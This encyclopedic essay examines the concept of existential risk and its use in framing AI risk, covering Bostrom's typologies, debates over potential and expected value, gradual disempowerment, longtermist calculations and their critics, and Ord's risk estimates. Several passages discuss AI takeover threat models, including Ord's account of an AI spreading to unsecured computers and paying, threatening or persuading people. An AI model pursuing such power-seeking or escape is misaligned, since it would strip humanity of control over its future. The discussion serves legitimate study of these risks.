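# Existential Risk: The Concept and Its Role in Framing AI Risk

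## What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in 2002. Researchers have since applied it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts, and increasingly to artificial intelligence. They call the event itself an existential catastrophe, and the risk is the chance that it happens. The definition matters for AI because many people who worry about AI do not expect everyone to die, but fear that humans will permanently lose control of their own future. Whether that loss counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined.

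Earlier authors had written mostly about extinction itself. The journalist Jonathan Schell, in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), and the astronomer Carl Sagan, in his 1983 writing on nuclear winter, considered what it would mean for a nuclear war to end the human species. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed a wider range of threats in *The End of the World* (1996). The astronomer Martin Rees also did so in *Our Final Century* (2003), a year after Bostrom's paper.

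### Bostrom's grid and four types

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope, meaning the size of the group in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly the event would affect each member of it. Three levels of scope and two of intensity give six cells, each with an example:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
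| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" covers death, but also a life sentence in prison or a severe and permanent brain injury, because either one destroys for good a person's chance of the life they hoped for. Existential risks are terminal on a global scale, threatening to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

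The two columns differ in whether humanity could recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years are both in the endurable column. Bostrom called both extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from them. A risk can also be real even if the catastrophe turns out to be physically impossible. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom held that the first test still carried an existential risk because nobody at the time could be sure.

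He then divided existential risks into four types, whose names echo T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends. A *bang* is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth. In one of his examples, people build a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

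In a *crunch*, people live on but never reach what Bostrom called posthumanity, a condition in which technology has given our descendants capacities far beyond those of present humans. For example, survivors of a collapsed civilization might be unable to rebuild an industrial society if their ancestors had already burned the easily extracted coal and oil.

A *shriek* is a posthuman world that achieves only a very small part of what was possible and desirable. Suppose someone copies a human mind into a computer, and the copy improves itself repeatedly until it can impose its preferences on everyone else. The result might be a narrow and selfish world, which Bostrom noted could even be "worse than worthless". In a *whimper*, the last type, a posthuman civilization gradually loses almost everything we value, perhaps because competition favours colonizers that use all their resources to send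 out more colonizers.

This scheme classifies risks by their outcomes, so one cause can fall under several types. A badly programmed superintelligence could cause a bang by killing everyone, or a shriek by taking over and carrying out its faulty goals in a world that goes on. Bostrom also described a shriek in which the machine works as intended, but the few people who control the first superintelligence use it to remake the world to suit their own peculiar values.

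One of the crunches, "technological arrest", involves no disaster. The transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult, and people never get there, though they might live in peace and comfort for millions of years. It still counts as an existential catastrophe because Bostrom measured the loss against what humanity could have become. Most people would not expect the word "existential" to include this, and critics have complained that the definition builds in one group's idea of a good future. Bostrom recognized that much depended on the meaning of "desirable", but he left the problem open. He pointed out that if a desirable future must include the people alive today, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then.

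Bostrom (2013) later made the value judgment explicit in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where he wrote of "premature" extinction and of lost potential for "desirable future development". He also enlarged the grid, so that an existential risk had to affect all, or almost all, future generations. He replaced the bangs and whimpers with four classes defined by their relation to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that could feasibly be achieved. In the first class, humanity goes extinct before reaching maturity, and in the second it stagnates permanently below it, as in technological arrest. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way, and in the fourth it reaches maturity without such flaws but then ruins its prospects.

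Bostrom observed that extinction and stagnation can be identified by description alone, while identifying a flawed realization requires deciding what is worth having. His example of a flawed realization is a rich, capable civilization of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys the wealth. He changed his mind, or at least his wording, about whether extinction has to be bad to count as an existential disaster. In 2002 he wrote that humanity's deliberate disappearance should not count if it really were better not to exist. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction and treated whether it was bad all things considered as a separate question.

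### Potential, prospects and two hard cases

Neither paper specified how to measure potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, showed why this matters with two stories about a totalitarian regime. In the first, the regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans starve. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, even though the regime had done the worst of the damage long before. Bostrom's definition correctly dates the catastrophe to the takeover. In the second story, humanity has a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that this takeover is an existential catastrophe, since it is the kind of event we should want to prevent. But if people later escape and recover, it is odd to call it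 one, because the loss was not permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, a takeover that leaves little chance of escape is an existential catastrophe because it immediately destroys most of the expected value. If the remaining chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe.

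Toby Ord nevertheless returned to the older language in his book *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He deliberately did not settle how potential depends on the futures still available, but one simple suggestion was to equate it with the best of them. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, saw a difficulty with this suggestion. Very good futures remain "open" to a totalitarian regime, or to an AI system that has taken over, in the sense that it could choose them if it wanted to, just as a person could choose to jump out of a window. If potential is equated with the best available future, a permanent dictatorship may therefore destroy no potential.

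The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, a future under the dictatorship 5, and extinction 0. Suppose also that flourishing was certain before the takeover, but now depends on a 1 percent chance of overthrowing the regime. The best available future is still worth 100, so there is no loss by the first test, but expected value has fallen from 100 to about 6.

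The 1 percent figure comes from *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), in which the Oxford philosopher Greaves surveys possible definitions. Greaves added that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after an extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. Ord had suggested asking instead how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves rejected that too, because many of the scenarios people fear, such as permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy in them.

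Once probabilities are involved, an event can be judged *ex post*, by how things in fact turn out, or *ex ante*, by the prospects at the time, a distinction drawn by Greaves. Judged ex post, a takeover that looks permanent but collapses after ten years was never an existential catastrophe, and those living under it could not know whether they were in one. Helping someone across the road could also count as an existential catastrophe ex post, if it led through a long and unpredictable chain of births and meetings to a world dictatorship a century later. Judged ex ante, the takeover is a catastrophe on the day it happens, whatever follows. If the regime then falls against the odds, its fall is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord named an "existential eucatastrophe", the opposite of an existential catastrophe. The notion of *risk* is ex ante on either approach, so the choice makes less difference to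 policy than one might think.

Carlsmith also raised a hard case for the ex ante approach. If astronomers discovered that the universe is much smaller than we had thought, the expected value of the future would drop sharply, because there would be less room for future people. This would be bad news, but surely not an existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had tried to avoid this problem by specifying objective probabilities, which do not change when someone learns new information. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a reader asked where such probabilities would come from. The reply was that they might be something like an average of the subjective probabilities of many hypothetical observers. The reader could not see how averaging subjective opinions would make them objective, and the exchange ended without agreement.

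Greaves's repair is more exact. Let *C* be the event in question and *X* the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after *C*) > α × [E(before) − E(after *X*)],

where E is expected value and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggested 90 percent and thought 50 percent reasonable too. In words, *C* has to cost a large share of what extinction would cost. In the invented example the takeover costs about 94 points out of a possible 100, so it passes at either setting.

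Whether an event counts as a catastrophe then depends on how to calculate expected value "after *C*". Greaves tested this on a case in which a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows, while the population still hopes for change. Years later, people find out. The ordinary way to update is to keep only the possible worlds in which they make the discovery. Nearly all of those worlds have a permanent dictatorship, so expected value collapses and the discovery counts as a catastrophe. Greaves preferred a method from decision theory called counterfactual imaging. This means taking each possible world in which people make no discovery and working out what would have happened there if they had. Where the regime was fragile, it would still have been fragile, and the evidence of its permanence would have been misleading. Expected value therefore hardly changes,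 and the discovery only reveals a catastrophe that happened at the takeover, which is what most people would want to say.

The smaller universe can be handled the same way, since an announcement by astronomers does not shrink the universe. Events that are already known remain awkward. If a lock-in happened in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, an evaluator in 2023 has already taken it into account, so adding it again changes nothing. The evaluator has to ask how the prospects looked before 2010. But this is a familiar puzzle about evidence in general, and a much smaller problem than implying that a dictatorship destroys no potential. Greaves concluded that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value. Carlsmith did not try to resolve the matter and used a looser definition, an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could *realistically*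 take. The word "realistically" excludes paths that depend on the dictator's improbable change of heart.

### Extinction, global catastrophe and suffering

These puzzles concern unusual cases. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the definitions would usually agree, and they advised people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, because everybody understands that term.

Extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. Greaves listed two existential catastrophes that would not involve extinction. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds, or climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without any catastrophe, by evolving into something else. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all use "humanity" broadly enough to include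 worthy successors. For Greaves, these could be artificial, provided they have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. This condition is important for AI risk because it means that replacement by machines would not automatically be a catastrophe. Greaves also pointed out that people who do not regard extinction as terrible, for instance because they give great weight to the harm humans do to other animals, may still dread a permanent tyranny and so have a use for the wider concept of existential catastrophe.

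A *global catastrophic risk* is a broader and looser category than an existential risk. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who used the term for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. The definition applies whether or not civilization could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if civilization never regained its prospects.

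Legislators have set the bar far lower. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must arise from a single incident. One airliner crash can kill several times as many people. The threshold may be sensible for a reporting law, but a company can manage "catastrophic risk" in California's sense without addressing existential risk.

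Risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a far greater scale than anything in history so far. They overlap with existential risks where the suffering is permanent, as under an everlasting and cruel regime. But extinction is not an s-risk, since it leaves nobody to suffer. Greaves described a case in which the suffering is temporary. A sadist creates an enormous number of people in this century, all of them in torment, then dies, and life returns to normal from 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could equal that of extinction. Greaves was inclined to exclude the case from existential risk by adding a condition of permanence, mainly because no realistic danger resembles it. Defining existential risk in terms of potential also fails to distinguish an empty universe from one full of torture. Both have lost their potential, yet anyone who cares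 about suffering will find the second far worse.

### Catastrophes without a moment

Most of the examples so far are single events, such as a takeover or a machine escaping control. Ord defined a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excluded combinations of events that are bad only in sum. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and distinguishes it from an accumulative view. On the accumulative view, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience, until a trigger that a more resilient society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

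Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. In it, fabricated media have made public records and even private messages hard to trust. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. States watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Researchers usually classify harms like these as AI ethics issues, and none of them would end civilization alone. The danger is that each makes the others harder to repair. The story is a thought experiment with no probability attached, so it supports little more than the claim that such a path is conceivable. It also still ends in something like a sudden catastrophe, with the gradual harms only preparing the way for it.

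Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under, without any collapse or AI rebellion. In their view, economies, cultures and states have so far served people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state that needs neither its citizens' labour nor their taxes, for example, has less reason to listen to them. The process reinforces itself, since whoever holds economic power can shape politics and culture.

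An existential catastrophe can be slow on Bostrom's definition, and the ones he called "whimpers" were gradual from the start. Slow catastrophes are a problem for definitions that require a single event to cause the loss. Suppose the expected value of the future falls by a fifth every year for ten years. No single year destroys most of the value, but almost nine tenths of it is gone by the end. One of the definitions Greaves considered can handle this case because it compares the objective prospects at two points in time, which can be a decade apart.

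Permanence is harder to establish. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse. They argue that handing decisions to machines is not enough to reach it, because people may keep the right to overrule a system or the means to replace it. The loss becomes existential only when no realistic way back remains, and each step towards that point needs its own evidence. They also accept that disempowered people might remain materially prosperous. In that case, one could accept all of Kulveit and colleagues' claims about power and still ask how much of the future's value had been lost, which would depend on what the machines did.

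In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes these scenarios from a sociological perspective, arguing that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe technology changing society but give society little influence in return. Their feedback loops only make matters worse. People who see their jobs and votes losing value would be expected to organize, strike, pass laws or fight, and any of these could slow or reverse the process. The mere belief that overwhelming AI is near might also set off upheavals before it arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

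This is a fair complaint about how likely the scenarios are, but it does not change the concept, because a disempowerment that people reverse is not permanent and therefore not existential. It also does not refute the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that people would lose the means of pushing back. A general strike, for example, has little force in an economy that no longer needs workers. Much therefore depends on whether people would resist before their labour and votes lost their influence, which neither side has established.

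## Why preventing existential catastrophe is given priority

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. Survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants throughout that time, while the second war would end human history near its beginning. Bostrom quoted the passage in 2013 to explain his view that existential catastrophes are especially bad mainly because they destroy the future.

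The case for giving priority to preventing existential catastrophes starts from three premises: the future could hold vastly more value than the present, an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of that value, and people alive today can make such a catastrophe less likely. If we also rank actions by their expected value, even a slight reduction in the risk seems better than almost anything else we could do. This is the best-known argument for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly. Strong longtermism holds that these effects matter most in our most important decisions.

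### From astronomical waste to maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that safety matters far more than the speed of technological development, even if delay means losing many potential lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, so whether it happens at all matters much more than when. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

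He addressed this conclusion mainly to total utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy lives is good. He thought many other views would support the same conclusion, provided they add up value across people and do not heavily discount the future.

Ten years later Bostrom gave a version that needs no space travel. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, the future holds 10^16 lives. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8. Reducing the risk of losing that future by this amount is then worth

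10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million. He proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction entirely, so the worst case is always extinction, and maximin would have us all start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

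Some critics fear that people could use sums like this to excuse almost any harm. The sum also faces objections on its own terms.

### Does it matter if happy people never exist?

Almost all of the 10^16 people in Bostrom's calculation do not exist yet, and they never would if humanity went extinct. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. If he was right, their never existing is no loss, and the calculation should count only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Multiplying that number by 10^-8 gives 80 lives instead of a hundred million. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that mosquito nets save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $400,000 worth of nets would also save 80 lives.

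Bostrom had conceded much of this in 2003. He estimated that on a "person-affecting" view, which counts only benefits and harms to particular people, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive. He put this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes extinction a very important concern but not a completely dominating one. The deaths still count on this view, however, and larger reductions in risk save many more people. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people alive today.

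Neutrality about creating people also has difficulties. Most of us think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but agony, so the interests of possible people seem to count in at least some cases. It is hard to explain why misery should count against creating someone if happiness does not count in favour. Several philosophers have offered explanations, but none is generally accepted.

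The objection is also weaker against catastrophes that people survive. There would still be future generations under a permanent tyranny, and someone who is neutral about how many people exist can still care how well they live. The strictest person-affecting views rule out even this concern, because any large event changes who meets whom and which children they have. The people born under the tyranny would not otherwise have existed, so it has made none of them worse off. Many philosophers take this result as a reason to reject these views.

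### What if the danger never passes?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that creating happy people is good. He objects that people who believe existential risk is high should expect the future to be short, which leaves less to save.

Suppose each century of human life has value *v*, each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to the end. The expected value of the future is then

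v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 percent per century, the expected value of the whole future is equal to that of only four centuries, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself, plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

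fr × v/r = fv.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century, whatever the level of risk. If the risk is 20 percent, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. If the risk is 1 percent, removing a tenth adds only 0.1 percentage points, but survival is worth a hundred centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk gains just one century. That is still the value of billions of lives, so the work is not pointless, but it is far less than 10^16 lives.

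Bostrom's figure is so much larger because it treats the billion years as if we could secure them all at once. Humanity would have to survive each of ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that even a 10^-8 chance of doing so requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, around a hundred thousand times higher.

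The same reasoning affects cost estimates. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adjusted this estimate for other dangers that might kill the same people anyway. The cost stayed the same if the total risk was 1 percent per century, but rose to between $7,100 and $20,000 if it was 20 percent. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

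Assuming that later centuries will be better than ours strengthens the case for reducing existential risk less than one might expect. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50 times as much as this century when the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only half as much as this century when it is 20 percent.

### The time of perils

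The result changes if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to a much lower level. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk now gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × V(safe),

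where V(safe) is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is always less than a century. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, times the value of what comes afterwards. The table gives the gain, in centuries of human life, from removing a tenth of this century's risk when that risk is 20 percent.

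| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain from preventing existential catastrophe is very large only if the dangerous period is short and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards. *High risk, low reward* compares this to one person's life. Someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life ahead if they survive, should do a great deal to get through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

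In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), published as *#72*, Ord gave a reason to expect the period to be short. He argued that a risk of one in six per century could last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or fail to survive. This shows that the period must end, but not that it will end in safety. Thorstad considered three reasons to expect safety and found them all weak. People who hope that humanity will grow wiser give few details. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety, treats consumption as the main source of danger, but most of the worry is about new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

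Thorstad set aside a fourth reason, that AI might end the danger by putting civilization under the control of one entity able to manage every other risk. For anyone worried about AI, this is the most important possibility, because it could make the coming decades decisive in whether the future is secured or lost. It would also give that entity enormous power, so protection against extinction might bring the lock-in that other people fear.

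In December 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that lasting safety does not have to be likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a state is possible, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. The value of reducing existential risk falls by a factor of a hundred, which hardly matters if the future might hold 10^52 people. By Thorstad's own formula, if the danger ended after two centuries and the later risk were one in a million, removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain about 16,000 centuries. Even a 1 percent chance that this scenario is correct would add about 160 centuries to the expected gain.

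Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answered that nobody had justified the 1 percent figure. A very high value requires a high risk now, a drop in risk of four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, no return to high risk for perhaps a billion years, and a huge and happy population. He saw no reason why the probability of all this should be close to 1 percent, or even to 10^-15. He argued that one can invent any number of extreme futures, including one in which a dictator tortures everybody for ages, and they cannot all have a substantial probability. In the comments on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that Thorstad was treating his own starting assumptions as the default and leaving everyone else to provide the arguments.

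The reply is right that a small chance of an enormous future can dominate the calculation. But the two sides still disagree about how small the chance is, and neither has a good way of measuring it. The claim that AI could lower the risk seems less far-fetched than Thorstad's torturing dictator, but it is a much stronger claim that the risk would then stay low for a billion years.

### Pascal's mugging

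Many people distrust arguments that rely on tiny probabilities of huge rewards. A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows why. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fabulous reward. You are almost certain he is lying, but he can keep raising the offer until the expected value of handing over the wallet is greater than the value of keeping it. If expected value were all that mattered, you would have to hand it over. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning, however small the probability, "fanaticism".

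One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad lists thresholds proposed by the Marquis de Condorcet (about one in 100,000), the mathematician Émile Borel (one in a million), and the philosopher Bradley Monton (about one in two quadrillion). The change of 10^-8 in Bostrom's calculation is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but above Monton's.

Estimates of the danger from AI are far above all these thresholds. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10 percent, and Carlsmith's first estimate of the risk by 2070 was about 5 percent. However, a decision to act should depend on the chance that the action would prevent a catastrophe. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They compared this with the one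 in a million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which is enough to make wearing a helmet sensible.

On the same figures, a $1,000 donation would have about a one in 100 billion chance of success. The donor can reasonably see it as part of a joint effort, as voters do, and the problem of tiny probabilities hardly arises for a government. Thorstad still worries that longtermists compound this uncertainty with doubts about the time of perils, the size of future populations and the correct moral theory. The resulting probability could fall below even Monton's threshold. This is a problem for anyone who ranks AI above every other cause because of the trillions of people who might live later, but not for someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of killing the people alive now.

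### Futures that are neither lost nor ideal

Even someone who accepts all three premises may doubt that maxipok follows. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and his co-author Assadi imagine that terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5 percent. If the future without such a government is worth 1, the expected values are

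without the world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
with the world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

Somebody following maxipok would choose the world government, even though it is the worse option, because a 5 percent loss is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi separate the gain from avoiding catastrophe, here 0.01, from the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs, here −0.05. Maxipok includes only the gain from avoiding catastrophe. In this example, the government would be worth having only if the extinction risk it removed were above 5 percent.

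Ignoring the second number would be safe if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Bostrom suggested that good civilizations might gradually converge on the best path. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. Another defence is that value has a ceiling, so any decent future comes close to it, which they find intuitive but inadequate. They also expect different groups to divide up the resources of space. If only some groups use their share well, the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. They conclude that people who care about the long term should also try to influence which values and institutions become locked in, and who holds power when they do. One of their main examples of when this could happen is the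 development of AI able to take over most human work.

A defender of maxipok can reply that Bostrom called it "at best" a rule of thumb and wrote that there are clearly other moral ends. A rule of thumb has to be compared with the other rules people might realistically use, so one counterexample does not refute it. Rival governments would probably find it much easier to agree that nobody should end the world than to agree on which values should shape it. Most changes lasting for millions of years may also ruin the future rather than make it 5 percent worse, in which case following maxipok would usually be right.

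This defence works for choices such as whether to fund asteroid detection or a new concert hall. It is less convincing when a measure that reduces the risk of extinction also determines who holds power afterwards. Many proposals for controlling AI are like this because they would restrict the technology to a few companies or governments.

### Does concern about AI depend on longtermism?

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave several moral grounds for preventing existential catastrophe besides the value of future lives. People alive now would suffer or die. We would also fail earlier generations, who handed down their work in the hope that others would continue it, so neglecting the risk might wrong "not only the people of the future, but the people of the past". Ord added that recklessness on this scale would show that humanity as a whole lacks prudence and patience, and that if we are alone in the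 universe, nobody else could take our place. Bostrom cited the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe some loyalty to the shared project of human history. These grounds do not depend on an estimate of 10^16 future lives, but they give little idea of how much to spend on prevention.

Concern for people now alive gives a clearer reason to prioritize preventing existential catastrophe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that the usual longtermist argument would require governments to place extreme burdens on their citizens for minute reductions in existential risk, which no democracy could accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on prevention than they do. By a rough calculation, lowering the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point would save about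 340,000 American lives in expectation. American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million, so this reduction would be worth about $3.4 trillion.

However, counting only people now alive can also favour taking the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that everyone alive will die anyway without new medicine. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, but a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If the chance that it kills everybody is *x*, building it lengthens the average life when

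(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. In models where safety research gradually reduces the danger, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. The man who had once thought a single percentage point of risk worth ten million years of waiting was now calculating in single digits, because he had left future generations out. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that this narrow view is the correct one.

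The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that the calculation also omits much of what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he expected that most would reject a gamble on everyone's life even at odds far better than Bostrom's limit. He thought nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. If most living people would refuse the gamble, that is a reason to delay even on a view that gives unborn people no weight.

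## How AI came to be treated as an existential risk

In his 2002 classification of existential risks, Bostrom included artificial intelligence as one danger among many. He listed eleven ways intelligent life could end in a sudden disaster, roughly in order of probability. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and gave no separate figure for AI. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster from all causes below 25 percent, but he gave no time frame.

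He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He argued that a ban on a profitable technology would probably fail, so people should try to influence the order in which technologies appear, speeding up those that protect us and slowing down those that threaten us. Humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and a superintelligence could help with other dangers. For example, it could shorten the wait between the first destructive nanorobots and a defence against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

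AI rose to the top of the list of existential risks over the next two decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had co-founded an institute to work on the problem, described the danger in a 2008 paper, and Bostrom developed the case at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, and that a very capable system would tend to seek power because power helps with most goals. Academics studied the subject at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, and at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Much of the money came from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Their largest funder, Open Philanthropy, made AI risk a priority in the mid-2010s.

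### Ord's one in ten

By 2020, when Ord published *The Precipice*, AI was in first place by a wide margin. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
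| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Ord meant these figures to show the right order of magnitude, and he thought each could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he explained the figure for AI as the product of two probabilities. He saw about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, roughly in line with surveys of AI experts and the public. If they did, he saw a 20 percent chance that humanity would lose control of its future. Our cognitive abilities let us decide what happens to orangutans, and a more intelligent system would take that advantage away from us. Such a system would not need robots to gain power, since Hitler and Stalin gained most of theirs by getting other people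 to act for them. An AI system could spread to unsecured computers and then pay, threaten or persuade people.

Ord had weaker evidence for the 20 percent than for the 50 percent. His main reason for it was that the people trying to align AI with human values found the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. But people who choose that work were probably worried before they started. Ord did not claim much precision, and said that an estimate of 2 percent was not very different from his own and would call for similar action.

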